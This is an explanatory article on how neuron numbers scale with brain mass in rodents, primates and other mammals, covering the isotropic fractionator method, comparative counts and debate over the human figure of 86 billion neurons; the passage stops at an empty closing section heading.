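# How neuron numbers scale in rodent and primate brains, and whether the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain

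## Why brain size was a poor guide, and how neurons are counted

A neuronal scaling rule is a power law that relates the mass of a brain, or of one part of it, to the number of neurons it contains, across a group of related species. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist then at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, and her colleagues derived such rules from cell counts that they began publishing in 2005. They found that larger rodent brains have more neurons, but that these neurons are also larger and less densely packed, while larger primate brains add neurons at a nearly constant density. They also concluded that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. This conclusion bears on the question of why humans are more capable than animals with larger brains. It is also relevant to the argument that, if human intelligence came from enlarging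 a primate brain, enlarging AI systems may achieve something similar.

A neuron is a nerve cell, which receives and sends signals, and the word here covers the cell body and all its branches. The brain's other cells, called non-neuronal cells, are mostly glia, which support neurons, but also include the cells of blood vessels. The cerebral cortex is the folded outer part of the brain, and in these counts it includes the white matter (bundles of nerve fibres) beneath it. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, makes up about a tenth of the human brain's mass but holds around 80% of its neurons.

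### The puzzle, and the encephalization quotient

An African elephant's brain weighs about 4.2 kg and a human brain about 1.5 kg. Some whales have brains larger than the elephant's. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) compares the capybara, a giant South American rodent with a 75 g brain, with the capuchin monkey, which has a 52 g brain but a much richer range of social and problem-solving behaviour. Cows and horses also have brains four to five times as large as a macaque's. The evidence for some of these rankings is weak, and she calls the monkeys' advantage over hoofed animals "anecdotally evident". The evidence is better among non-human primates, where a 2007 meta-analysis by Deaner and colleagues found that absolute brain size predicted a species' cognitive performance better than any relative measure did. So brain size seems to be a useful guide to cognitive ability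 within the primates but not between primates and other mammals.

For decades the usual answer was to correct for the body. Bigger animals have bigger brains, but brain mass grows more slowly than body mass, and in 1973 Harry Jerison described the trend across mammals with a power function:

expected brain mass = 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3), with both masses in grams.

The encephalization quotient (EQ) is an animal's brain mass divided by this expected mass. For a 65 kg person, the formula gives an expected brain mass of about 194 g, so a 1,400 g brain has an EQ of about 7. Published values for humans run from 7 to 8, the highest of any mammal. When the expected mass is calculated from monkeys and apes alone, the human EQ is still above 3. Gorillas and orangutans are as large as humans or larger, but their brains are about a third the size. By this measure, humans look exceptional and rank above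 elephants and whales, despite those animals' larger brains.

Capuchins have much higher EQs than gorillas, but gorillas outrank them in Deaner's comparison of cognitive performance. It is also unclear why a high EQ should improve cognition. The usual explanation is that an animal needs a certain amount of brain to run its body and can use the rest for thinking. If so, two animals with the same EQ can have very different amounts of brain left over for thinking. Suppose both have an EQ of 2, but one has a 20 g brain where the formula predicts 10 g, and the other has a 200 g brain where it predicts 100 g. The second has ten times as much left over.

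EQ also depends on which species are used to fit the trend line. When Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues fitted the line to their own sample of monkeys and prosimians (the group that includes lemurs and galagos), the mass of the human brain differed by only 10% from that expected for a human body. The outliers were the great apes, especially gorillas, which have very large bodies for their brains. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon had argued that primates in general have high EQs because of a change in how their bodies grow rather than their brains, a distinction that EQ alone cannot show.

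These comparisons relied on a usually unstated assumption that two brains of equal mass hold about the same number of neurons, whatever the species. Comparing a capybara with a capuchin by brain mass depends on it, and so does computing an EQ. If a brain's abilities depend on how many neurons it has, and a gram of capuchin brain holds many more than a gram of capybara brain, that may resolve the puzzle. In the early 2000s nobody could check, because nobody had direct counts for whole brains across a range of species. Later counts gave the capuchin more than twice as many neurons as the capybara.

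### Why slices do not suit a whole brain

Stereology was the standard way to count brain cells, and still is for many purposes. An anatomist cuts the tissue into thin slices, stains them, and counts cells inside small virtual boxes placed at regular intervals through a sample of the slices. Dividing the count by the fraction of the tissue inside the boxes gives an estimate for the whole structure.

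Cutting tissue into slices also causes counting errors. *The Isotropic Fractionator as a Tool for Quantitative Analysis* explains that a nucleus can lie partly in one slice and partly in the next, so a careless count includes it twice. The knife can also destroy cells at the cut faces. In *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014) found that the top and bottom tenths of their slices each held only about 40% of the average count. Including those layers would have lowered their total by about 13%. Stereologists have methods for dealing with these errors.

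Uneven density is harder to deal with. A milligram of human cerebellum holds roughly 35 times as many neurons as a milligram of human cortex (calculated from Herculano-Houzel's figures), and density also varies within each structure. A sample that slightly over-represents a dense region will therefore throw off the total. For this reason, Herculano-Houzel and Lent (2005) argued that stereology works only for well-defined structures with a uniform make-up, not for the whole brain. In the BrainFacts interview *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?*, Herculano-Houzel compared the task to running a poll without knowing how people are distributed. You get a number, but you have little idea whether it is accurate.

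### The isotropic fractionator

Her solution was to make the brain tissue uniform before counting its cells. *Numbers under review* (2012), an article in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, describes how she took this "bold and half crazy" idea to Roberto Lent, a colleague at the university, because she had no laboratory of her own. The method they published in 2005, the isotropic fractionator ("isotropic" means the same in every direction), involves turning brain tissue into a uniform soup of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in samples. The protocol in Herculano-Houzel's *The Isotropic Fractionator* (2014) is roughly as follows.

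1. The researchers soak the brain in a fixative, paraformaldehyde, for two to four weeks. This toughens the nuclei so that they survive what comes next.
2. They dissect the brain into the parts they want to compare, such as the cortex, the cerebellum and the rest, and weigh each part.
3. They grind each part in a detergent solution, using a glass tube with a close-fitting piston, until no specks remain. The detergent dissolves the outer membranes of the cells and leaves the nuclei whole. Large structures go through in portions of about a gram.
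4. They collect all the liquid, including several rinses of the glassware, and add DAPI, a fluorescent dye that binds to DNA and so lights up every nucleus. Then they top up the liquid to a volume they can read exactly.
5. They turn the tube over 10 to 20 times to spread the nuclei evenly, draw four small samples at once, and count the nuclei in a known volume of each under a microscope. If the standard deviation of the four counts exceeds 15% of their mean, they mix and count again. The average, scaled up to the full volume, gives the total number of nuclei.
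6. They treat a further sample with an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons and absent from other cells. They examine at least 500 nuclei and note what share carries the label. That share times the total is the number of neurons, and the remainder are non-neuronal cells.

Converting the number of nuclei to the number of cells requires only one assumption, that every brain cell has exactly one nucleus. The calculation does not use brain volume, so tissue that shrinks or swells during processing does not change the count.

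This example uses invented round numbers. A 2 g piece of tissue yields 40 ml of suspension. The four samples average 100 nuclei in 0.0001 ml, which makes 1 million nuclei per ml and 40 million in total. Of 500 nuclei checked for NeuN, 300 (60%) are labeled. The piece therefore held 24 million neurons and 16 million non-neuronal cells, and its neuronal density was 12,000 neurons per milligram of tissue. With counts of this size, chance alone gives the neuron estimate an error of about 6%.

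Herculano-Houzel and Lent first tried the method on adult rats. They found about 330 million cells in the brain. Of these, 200 million were neurons, almost 70% of them in the cerebellum. Estimates varied by less than 10% between animals, and each took about a day.

Researchers had tried part of this method in the 1950s, when they ground up brain tissue and counted the nuclei. Critics objected that the grinding might destroy some of them. Researchers also had no good way to tell a neuron's nucleus from any other until a 1992 paper on NeuN provided one. The procedure has changed little since 2005. A recent study, *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used the same detergent, the same dye and the same four samples.

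### How well the counts hold up

Miller and colleagues did the most direct test, using both halves of the brain of one 53-year-old chimpanzee. They applied the fractionator to the right primary visual cortex, the area where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, and stereology to the left. They counted nuclei from the right side both by eye and with a flow cytometer, a machine that counts particles as they stream past a laser.

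| Method | Side | All cells | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractionator, counted by eye | Right | 998 million | 652 million |
| Fractionator, counted by machine | Right | 1,016 million | 665 million |
| Stereology | Left | 961 million | 695 million |

The totals agree to within about 5%, but the fractionator's figure for neuronal density was 13% below the stereological one, a statistically significant difference. This could be due to stray white matter in the dissected samples, a slight stretching of the cortex when the researchers flattened it, or a real loss of neurons during grinding, which is the objection from the 1950s. Since the two methods were not used on the same tissue, a natural difference between the hemispheres may have hidden or exaggerated any error.

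This is good evidence, but it comes from one region of one animal. Herculano-Houzel also cites a comparison by Bahney and von Bartheld, who found that the fractionator gave results similar to those of stereology. She describes both groups as independent, but the chimpanzee group was not entirely so, since one of its members, Jon Kaas, had already published with her. Any such comparison is also limited to cases where stereology works well, and the fractionator was invented because stereology does not work well on whole brains.

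Neves, Guimarães and colleagues (2019), in *The reliability of the isotropic fractionator method*, tested the method's consistency by having several experimenters repeatedly count the same mouse tissue. Reliability was fairly high, especially for total cells. Most of the variation in total cell counts in the cortex came from differences between experimenters, while most of the variation in neuron counts came from the NeuN staining and random error. Such biases hardly matter when two species differ several-fold, but they matter more when researchers pool data from different laboratories or claim that a species lies within 10% of a prediction.

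NeuN does not label Purkinje cells (the large output neurons of the cerebellum), the mitral cells of the olfactory bulb or the neurons of the inferior olive in the brainstem, so the method strictly counts NeuN-positive nuclei, not all neurons. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, a study of carnivores, treats the missing types as negligible for totals in the major brain structures. That seems fair for the cortex and the cerebellum, where other neurons vastly outnumber them.

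Dissection is probably the weaker point. According to Herculano-Houzel's own protocol, it limits how reliable individual counts are, because two people may draw the border of a region in different places. Grinding also permanently destroys the arrangement of the cells, an objection that stereologists raise in *Total Number Is Important*. The count does not show which layer a neuron was in, how large it was, how many connections it made or what it connected to. Researchers can infer average neuron size from density, but they cannot recover the connections.

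### Replacing the 100 billion

Until 2009 most neuroscientists would have said that the number of neurons in the human brain was known. Textbooks gave 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glia. Herculano-Houzel grew suspicious after she surveyed some 2,200 people about the brain and almost 60% agreed that humans use only 10% of it. She wondered whether the myth came from the idea that neurons are a tenth of all brain cells, so she looked for the source of the cell counts but could not find one. Lent had just written a textbook called *One Hundred Billion Neurons*. When she asked him how he knew, he replied, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, "Look, everybody knows, every book says so." In 2007 the two informally asked senior neuroscientists about the numbers. Most gave the standard figures, and none could cite an original reference.

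Published estimates of the number of neurons in the human brain ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to 1 trillion in 1981 before settling at 100 billion around 1991, according to *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024). In 1988, Williams and Herrup added up the available partial counts and reached about 85 billion neurons, though Herculano-Houzel notes that other counts for the cortex and cerebellum would have brought the sum above 120 billion.

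The claim that the human brain has ten times as many glia as neurons is inconsistent with the ratios found in its parts. Glia outnumber neurons by less than two to one in the grey matter of the cortex, and in the cerebellum neurons outnumber glia by at least 25 to one. An overall ratio of ten to one would require nearly a trillion glia in the remaining structures, which make up less than a tenth of the brain's mass. Von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel reviewed 150 years of cell counting in *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016) and concluded that the evidence from tissue slices had always supported a ratio of about one to one.

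In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, working with Herculano-Houzel and Lent, applied the fractionator to the brains of four men and reported averages of 86 billion neurons and 85 billion non-neuronal cells. Goriely disputes whether four brains are enough to give such an exact figure for neurons. The new neuron estimate differed only modestly from the earlier one and almost matched Williams and Herrup's, but the estimate for glia fell by more than a factor of ten. Ben Barres of Stanford, who studied glia, remained convinced that they make up at least 80% of human brain cells, according to Scientific American's *Know Your Neurons*. He based this on calculations from DNA levels in the developing brain, and he acknowledged that nobody had rigorously determined the ratio in published research.

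## How rodent and primate brains grow as they gain neurons

Once Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues could count the neurons in a whole brain, they compared species to find out how much heavier a brain becomes as it gains neurons. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that the answer was the same for all mammals. *Not All Brains Are Made the Same* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) reviews the evidence behind that assumption, which goes back to Franz Nissl's observation in 1898 that neurons lie further apart in larger brains. In 1952 Tower and Elliott found that neuronal density in the cortex fell as brain volume increased, with an exponent of −0.32. But they and later researchers pooled unrelated species, so nobody knew whether the trend held within each group of mammals.

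### The rule, and what it implies about the size of neurons

The neuronal scaling rule has the form

M = c × N^a

where M is the mass of the brain (or of one structure), N is its number of neurons, and c and a are constants for a group of species. To find them, the researchers take logarithms of both quantities, plot one point per species and fit a straight line. The slope of the line is the exponent, a. Multiplying the neurons by 10 multiplies the mass by 10^a.

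Neuronal density, D, is the number of neurons divided by the mass, so

D = N / M = N / (c × N^a) = (1/c) × N^(1−a).

If brain mass is proportional to N^a, where N is the number of neurons, then neuron density does not depend on N when a is 1. When a is 1.5, density varies as N^(−0.5), so a brain with 100 times the neurons weighs 1,000 times as much and has a tenth of the density.

Neuron density could fall because the neurons are larger or because other cells take up more of the space between them. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, checked the second possibility in 41 mammal species. The mass of each brain structure rose with its number of non-neuronal cells with an exponent of 1.020 ± 0.026 (the ± figures here are standard errors). A milligram of tissue therefore holds roughly the same number of non-neuronal cells in small and large brains,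 and in the cortex and the cerebellum. The group infers that these cells vary little in size and fill a fairly fixed share of the tissue. Neurons fill the rest, so when a milligram holds fewer neurons, they must be larger on average.

They compare the tissue to a full bowl of peaches. Counting the pits gives the average size of a peach, but doesn't show whether the pit or the flesh has grown. Similarly, neuron density gives the average size of a whole neuron, including all its branches, but doesn't show which part is larger or which types of neuron have changed. Elston and Manger's direct measurements of neurons agree with the density results. The branches that receive signals grow steeply with cortical area across rodent species, and far less across primates.

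### The rodent and primate counts

Herculano-Houzel, Bruno Mota and Lent published the rodent study in 2006. Their six species included the mouse, rat, guinea pig, agouti (a South American relative of the guinea pig) and capybara. The main results are quoted in *Comparative cellular composition of the brains of six rodent species*, an entry in BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological measurements. Body mass varied more than 1,000-fold and brain mass somewhat less than 200-fold, but the number of neurons rose only 22-fold. According to a companion entry, the number of non-neuronal cells increased 86-fold from mouse to capybara, while their density fell only about twofold. Neuronal density fell much more, though by less than a factor of ten in every structure.

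Herculano-Houzel, Collins, Wong and Kaas followed with the primate study in 2007. BioNumbers' *Comparative cellular composition of the brain of the tree shrew* describes the sample as six primates, from the marmoset to the macaque, and the tree shrew, a small mammal closely related to primates. Across the primates, brain mass rose almost in proportion to the number of neurons, and neuronal density did not change systematically with brain size. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013) report in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* that including the tree shrew makes no difference to the results.

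Herculano-Houzel collected the exponents in her 2009 review. The primate values exclude humans. The columns for a tenfold increase in neurons are calculated from the exponents.

| Structure | Rodent exponent | Rodent mass with 10 times the neurons | Primate exponent | Primate mass with 10 times the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 1.550 | 35 times | 1.056 | 11 times |
| Cerebral cortex | 1.744 | 55 times | 1.077 | 12 times |
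| Cerebellum | 1.372 | 24 times | 0.990 | 10 times |

Exponents fitted to only six species are imprecise. By 2011 Herculano-Houzel had data for nine rodents, a rabbit and a dozen primates (this time including humans), and she gave 95% confidence intervals. For the whole brain, the exponent was 1.499 (1.253 to 1.746) in the rodent group and 1.130 (1.050 to 1.211) in primates. So ten times the neurons would make a rodent brain 18 to 56 times heavier and a primate brain 11 to 16 times heavier. The two ranges do not overlap, but the gap is small. The primate interval also excludes 1, the exponent at which brain mass would grow in proportion to neuron number. The difference between the groups is clearer in the cortex, where the exponent was 1.699 (1.478 to 1.921) in the rodent group and 1.087 (0.922 to 1.251) in primates.

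The true uncertainty is probably larger than these intervals, because they treat every species as an independent data point, although two macaque species resemble each other partly because they share a recent ancestor. In 2009 Herculano-Houzel argued that correcting for ancestry would not serve her purpose, which was only to describe how brain size relates to neuron numbers within an order. That seems a fair defence of using the rule to describe species whose neurons have been counted, but a weaker defence of using it to make predictions about other species.

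### Rodent and primate brains of the same size

Because the rodent and primate rules have different exponents, the difference in neuron numbers grows with brain size. Herculano-Houzel illustrated this with hypothetical rodent and primate brains of 1.5 kg, about the mass of a human brain. The rodent brain would have 12 billion neurons, including 2 billion in the cortex, while the primate brain would have 93 billion, including 25 billion in the cortex. That is about 8,000 neurons per milligram in the rodent brain and 62,000 in the primate brain.

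She also calculated that a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons, the human number, would weigh about 35 kg. It would have about seven times as many neurons as the 1.5 kg rodent brain but weigh more than twenty times as much. The largest known brains, those of whales, weigh about 9 kg, and she called a 35 kg brain "probably physiologically unattainable".

The exact figures are less reliable than the contrast between them. The largest brain in the rodent sample, the capybara's, weighs 75 g. The hypothetical 1.5 kg rodent brain is 20 times heavier than that, and the 35 kg brain is nearly 500 times heavier. When extrapolating that far beyond the data, small changes in the exponent change the estimates a lot. With the constants that Herculano-Houzel published in 2011, the 1.5 kg rodent brain would have about 15 billion neurons, and the one with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 20 kg instead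 of 35 kg.

Rodents and primates with brains of similar size can be compared directly, without extrapolation. The agouti, a rodent, and the owl monkey, a primate, have brains of about the same mass, but the agouti has 857 million neurons and the owl monkey 1,468 million. In the cortex, the agouti has 113 million and the owl monkey 442 million, about four times as many. The capybara, also a rodent, has 1.6 billion neurons, 0.3 billion of them in the cortex. The capuchin, a primate with a smaller brain than the capybara's, has 3.7 billion, with 1.1 billion in the cortex. Per milligram of brain, the capuchin has more than three times as many neurons as the capybara.

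In both pairs, the primate has about twice as many neurons as the rodent in the whole brain but four times as many in the cortex. A large share of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, where rodents and primates differ less.

These rules describe differences between species, not between individuals of the same species. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* used the fractionator to count neurons in 19 male mice of the same age and found that those with larger brains did not have more neurons.

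### Primates as the exception

With only rodents and primates to compare, researchers could not tell which group was unusual. They have since answered this question by counting neurons in more species.

*Cellular scaling rules for the brains of an extended number of primate species* (Gabi, Collins and colleagues, 2010) added humans and five other primates to the original six species. The enlarged sample ranged from the mouse lemur, one of the smallest primates, to baboons and humans. The new counts were a useful test of the 2007 rules, which predated them. The new species fitted those rules, and the updated exponents were similar.

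In 2014, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues added shrews and moles, hoofed mammals, and afrotherians (a group of African origin that includes elephants and elephant shrews) to the comparison. In the cortex, all the non-primates fell along one line, with an exponent of 1.688 ± 0.051, while the primate exponent was 1.087 ± 0.074. Rodents therefore follow the common mammalian pattern, from which primates depart. Monkeys have three to five times as many cortical neurons as rodents or hoofed mammals with a cortex of the same mass.

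Primates add neurons at nearly constant density in the cortex and the cerebellum, but not in the rest of the brain. Shrews and moles also do this in the cerebellum. In the remaining structures, from the brainstem to the striatum (a region deep in the forebrain), the researchers fitted a single line to primates and rodents, with an exponent of 1.400 ± 0.077, although the points scatter more widely.

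The primary visual cortex is unusually dense in primates and holds about a third of all cortical neurons in non-human primates. The researchers argue that this could explain a difference of about 30%, but not one of three to five times. The primary visual cortex is also the densest area of the mouse's cortex.

*Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues, 2014) reports cell counts for five hoofed mammals: a pig, a springbok, a blesbok, a greater kudu and a young giraffe. The pig's brain weighed 58 g, slightly more than a capuchin's, but its cortex had 293 million neurons against the capuchin's 1.1 billion. The giraffe's brain weighed 528 g, ten times as much as the capuchin's, but its cortex had only about 1.5 times as many neurons. One animal per species is a small sample, but individual variation is unlikely to account for differences this large.

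Kazu and colleagues also predicted that whales, close relatives of hoofed mammals, would have fewer cortical neurons than humans despite their larger brains. In 2025 the same research group tested this on a minke whale. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* reports a cortex of about 2 kg with 3.2 billion neurons. The primate rule predicted 35.9 billion. The rule for non-primates predicted 3.4 billion, which is impressively close given how far the whale is outside the range of the original rodent data.

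The new figure is uncertain, partly because the researchers counted the neurons in half of one brain and doubled the result. More seriously, it is only a quarter of the 12.8 billion cortical neurons that Eriksen and Pakkenberg estimated for this species in 2007 using stereology. The fractionator group suspects that the earlier study sampled too little of the cortex. But the two methods agreed to within about 5% in the chimpanzee, so the gap here needs an explanation. The group preserved the other half of the whale's brain for study in slices, which could help settle the question.

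The whale study also gives updated exponents from a larger sample that includes carnivores and marsupials. For non-primates, the exponent is 1.576 ± 0.052 in the cortex and 1.291 ± 0.041 in the whole brain. The cortical exponent is a little lower than in 2014 and still far from the primate one, but the whole-brain exponent is much closer to the primate value of 1.130. *Scaling the human niche* (2025), which reuses Herculano-Houzel's data, also finds that total neuron numbers scale consistently across mammals, while primates stand out for having more cortical neurons for their brain size. The brown bear has 37 neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, compared with about four in most mammals, and the whale study excludes it when fitting the trend in cortical density.

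Most of these counts come from one network of laboratories. Researchers elsewhere now build on them, including in two recent papers that did not independently repeat the counts. Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, accepts that neuron density falls less steeply in primates than in other placental mammals. *Brain scaling and diversity in musteloids* (2026), which covers the group that includes weasels and raccoons, uses the 2014 findings to explain why a brain region might gain neurons without growing much in volume.

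### How constant primate density is

Neuronal density in primates is only approximately constant, although descriptions of the primate rule often call it constant. In the 2014 analysis, density in the primate cortex fell as the number of neurons rose, with an exponent of −0.150 ± 0.064, a trend that was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). At that rate, a cortex with 100 times the neurons has half the density. In the other mammals, the exponent was −0.688 ± 0.052, so the same increase in neurons leaves about a twenty-fourth of the density.

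The primate exponents differ slightly from what the derivation above predicts. The density exponent should equal 1 minus the mass exponent. This works exactly for the non-primates (1 − 1.688 = −0.688), but for the primates it gives −0.087, not −0.150. The two primate fits most likely used different sets of species, since the mass exponent of 1.087 is identical to the one published in 2011. With either density exponent, the decline in density is slight compared with that in other mammals.

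The slight fall in neuron density across the primate cortex as a whole may also occur mainly in the white matter. *Allometric scaling of brain activity explained by avalanche criticality* (2025) uses exponents for grey matter volume alone, which are 1.587 in rodents and 0.918 in primates. An exponent below 1 means that the grey matter does not become sparser as primates gain neurons. If so, the fall would come from white matter that grows a little faster than the number of neurons.

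The human cortex has a lower neuron density than the mouse cortex, even though density is nearly constant within primates. *Of mice and men* (2025) reports about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre in the human temporal cortex and 137,600 in the mouse's. Mice have very small brains, and small brains are dense in every group. The smallest primates have about the same cortical density as other mammals with a cortex of that size. As the cortex gains neurons, density drops sharply in the other mammals but only slightly in primates.

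### What may have changed in primate development

This overlap among the smallest species is part of the case for how the primate rule arose. Afrotherians split from the ancestors of rodents and hoofed mammals more than 100 million years ago, yet all three groups share the same rule for the cortex. The simplest explanation is that they inherited it from a common ancestor and primates later diverged. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues propose that the division of precursor cells, which sets the number of neurons, is normally linked during development to the growth of each neuron's cell body and branches. In most mammals, a cortex that produces more neurons also grows larger neurons. They suggest that some change in early primates largely broke this link in the cortex and the cerebellum, so later species could add neurons without enlarging them much.

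Primates also evolved a higher ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum. The ratio is about two in rodents, afrotherians, shrews and moles, and averages nearly 14 in primates. It is about seven in hoofed mammals, so they too shifted neurons towards the cortex, but they don't pack them as densely as primates do.

The group suggests that all these mammals share a mechanism for adding non-neuronal cells. Developing tissue would add glia and blood-vessel cells until they matched the total mass of neurons, whether that mass consisted of many small neurons or a few large ones. This would explain why the density of non-neuronal cells stays steady even though neuron density varies widely.

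All of this is inferred from adult brains. In 2014 the researchers did not know which genes or cellular pathways were involved, but they expected them to be among those that control neuron size and link it to neuron number.

Even if neurons stay small as the cortex grows, fibres between distant regions have to be longer. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel notes that if neurons kept the same degree of connection, cortical volume should rise as N^(4/3), where N is the number of neurons. This is faster than it rises in primates. Her group found that in larger primate brains, a smaller share of cortical neurons send a fibre into the white matter, and the fibres do not become noticeably thicker on average, which may explain the slower growth. A large primate cortex therefore relies more on local connections and has relatively few long ones.

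## How well the human brain fits the primate rule

Calling the human brain a scaled-up primate brain can mean that it has as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its mass, or that it has the mass expected for a primate with a human-sized body. The human brain seems to have roughly the expected number of neurons for its mass, but to be far larger than expected for its body.

### Neurons for brain mass

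Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*, used the fractionator to count the neurons in four men's brains from a brain bank in São Paulo. The men had died at 50, 51, 54 and 71 of causes unrelated to the brain, and none had shown cognitive impairment. The researchers left out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, because the cut at autopsy fell at different levels. They compared the counts with scaling rules the group had fitted two years earlier using only non-human primates, so human data did not influence the prediction.

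The table shows two sets of predictions. The first gives what each part of a 1,500 g brain should weigh and contain. The second is based on the actual weight of each part of the men's brains.

| Structure | Predicted for a 1,500 g primate brain | Predicted from the actual human mass | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 93 billion | 94 billion (1,508 g) | 86 billion |
| Cerebral cortex | 25 billion (1,412 g) | 22 billion (1,233 g) | 16 billion |
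| Cerebellum | 61 billion (121 g) | 78 billion (154 g) | 69 billion |
| Remaining structures | not given | 0.6 billion (118 g) | 0.7 billion |

The first set comes from Herculano-Houzel's 2009 review. Its text gives 70 billion neurons for the cerebellum and its table gives 61 billion, but only 61 billion fits the cerebellum's scaling rule.

The human brain's total neuron count fits the primate rule well, at about 8% below the prediction. The cortex fits much less well, with about a third fewer neurons than predicted for a 1,500 g primate brain. The human cortex is lighter than predicted, but this explains only about 2.6 billion of the 8.7 billion missing neurons. The rest of the shortfall is due to lower neuron density, as the cortex has 27% fewer neurons than the rule predicts for its actual mass.

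This is hard to see in the total because most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum. The cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass but holds only 19% of its neurons. Cerebellar neurons are mostly very small, cortical neurons are larger, and the cortex as defined in these counts is about half white matter by mass. If the cortex had exactly matched the prediction for its mass, the brain's total would have risen only from 86 to 92 billion neurons.

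The human cortex's 19% share of the brain's neurons is not unusual. In 15 of the 18 species that Herculano-Houzel reviewed, the cortex held between 13% and 28% of the brain's neurons, even though its share of brain mass ranged from 42% in the mouse to 82% in humans. The large mass of the human cortex is therefore poor evidence that it holds an unusually large share of the brain's neurons.

Azevedo and colleagues defend the fit by pointing out that the human brain deviates from the rules no more than the six species used to derive them. That standard is reasonable but loose, because it rests on only six species. Non-neuronal cells fit less well than neurons, with 85 billion counted against 113 billion predicted. The fractionator count for the cortex may also be too low. Earlier stereological studies estimated 19 to 23 billion or 21 to 26 billion neurons in the human cortex, which would remove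 most or all of the shortfall. But the fractionator count is the fairer comparison because the prediction is also based on fractionator counts.

### How far the rule has to stretch

The largest brain in the original primate sample was a macaque's, which weighs less than 100 g, so the prediction for humans extends the line to a brain more than 15 times heavier. If the line keeps its value at the macaque's brain mass but has the exponent of 1.130 from Herculano-Houzel's 2011 data instead of 1.056, the prediction for a 1,500 g brain falls from 93 billion neurons to about 78 billion. The men's count is then 10% above the prediction instead of 8% below it. The separate rules for the parts of the brain are also slightly inconsistent at this size, since they predict that the cortex and cerebellum of a 1,500 g brain together weigh 1,533 g.

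The agreement within 8% is therefore partly luck. The comparison supports the conclusion that the human total is within perhaps 20% of what a primate brain of this size should have.

Great apes could help test the primate rule, because their brains are between those of monkeys and humans in size. A gorilla's brain is about three times as large as a baboon's and a third as large as a human's. In 2011 Herculano-Houzel and Jon Kaas concluded that gorilla and orangutan brains also follow the primate rules, but their evidence came largely from the cerebellum. As Herculano-Houzel described the work in 2009, they counted cells in the cerebellum of several orangutans and one gorilla, used the primate rules to predict the sizes of the cerebellum and cortex, and found that the predictions matched the real sizes.

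This is decent evidence that the ape cerebellum has the usual primate density. It is weaker evidence about the cortex, since a cortex of the expected size could still have fewer neurons than expected, as the human cortex apparently does.

### Nine brains and a disputed average

Goriely, a mathematician at Oxford, accepts the counting method for the sake of argument and asks what four brains can show about everyone else's. From the published mean, standard deviation and range, he worked out the four totals as 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. He then calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average man:

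mean ± t × s/√n = 86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4 ≈ 86 ± 13 billion

Here, s is the standard deviation, n is the number of brains, and t is a multiplier that grows as the sample shrinks. The interval runs from 73 to 99 billion. The calculation assumes that neuron numbers follow a normal distribution, and four brains are too few to check this.

The interval may also be too narrow. Azevedo and colleagues kept the 71-year-old in the sample because his brain had about as many cells as the others. Selecting a brain for its similarity to the rest makes the spread look smaller than it is.

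Goriely found one other set of whole-brain counts, which Lent's group published in 2013 as part of a study of Alzheimer's disease. The healthy comparison group was five women aged 71 to 84. Their neuron totals ranged from 62 to 72 billion and averaged 67 billion, with a 95% interval of 61 to 73 billion. That interval barely touches the men's, and every woman had fewer neurons than any of the men.

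Two researchers replied in 2025, in the journal that had published the critique. Lent's *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025) defended the figure and stressed how hard it is to study human brains after death, but recommended using neuron estimates cautiously. According to a post on the blog Darwinian Conservatism, *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), Christopher von Bartheld agreed that it would be absurd to say every human brain has exactly 86 billion neurons. He argued that rough estimates and ranges are still worth having, because people's brains differ with sex, age, brain mass and life history.

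Biological variation surely accounts for some of the spread, but it does not by itself explain why the men and women differ so much. The women's average was 22% below the men's, while the standard deviation was about 9% of the mean among the men and 7% among the women. If biological variation were the whole explanation, the totals within each group would probably have varied more. Goriely makes this objection to an earlier version of the argument, and the replies don't seem to have settled it.

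Sex differences in particular regions are unlikely to explain a gap of 19 billion neurons. *Do age and sex impact on the absolute cell numbers* found 34% more neurons in men than in women in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, but that region has fewer than 2 billion cells of all kinds. Age is not an obvious explanation either, since healthy people seem to lose few cortical neurons as they get older. The gap could still come from a systematic difference in how the two groups of researchers dissected or stained the tissue.

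Brain mass explains part of the gap. The women's brains averaged 1,291 g against 1,509 g for the men's. Scaling the primate prediction down to the women's average gives

94 × (1,291/1,509)^(1/1.056) ≈ 81 billion neurons.

The women's count of 67 billion is 17% below the prediction, about twice the men's shortfall. By the same calculation, the lightest of the women's brains, at 1,014 g, had 12% more neurons than predicted, and the two heaviest had about 28% fewer. Herculano-Houzel had warned in 2009 that the rule need not hold between people, so these individual differences do not contradict it.

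Goriely is right that the data do not justify "86 billion" as a precise average for humanity. The nine brains average about 76 billion, and "roughly 60 to 100 billion" is a safer description. But this uncertainty is small compared with the difference between the primate and rodent predictions. Even the lowest of the nine counts is five times the 12 billion neurons expected of a 1.5 kg rodent brain, or four times the 15 billion that the 2011 constants give. Counting more brains could easily move the human average by 10 billion but is very unlikely to bring it near the rodent figure.

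### Brain mass for body mass

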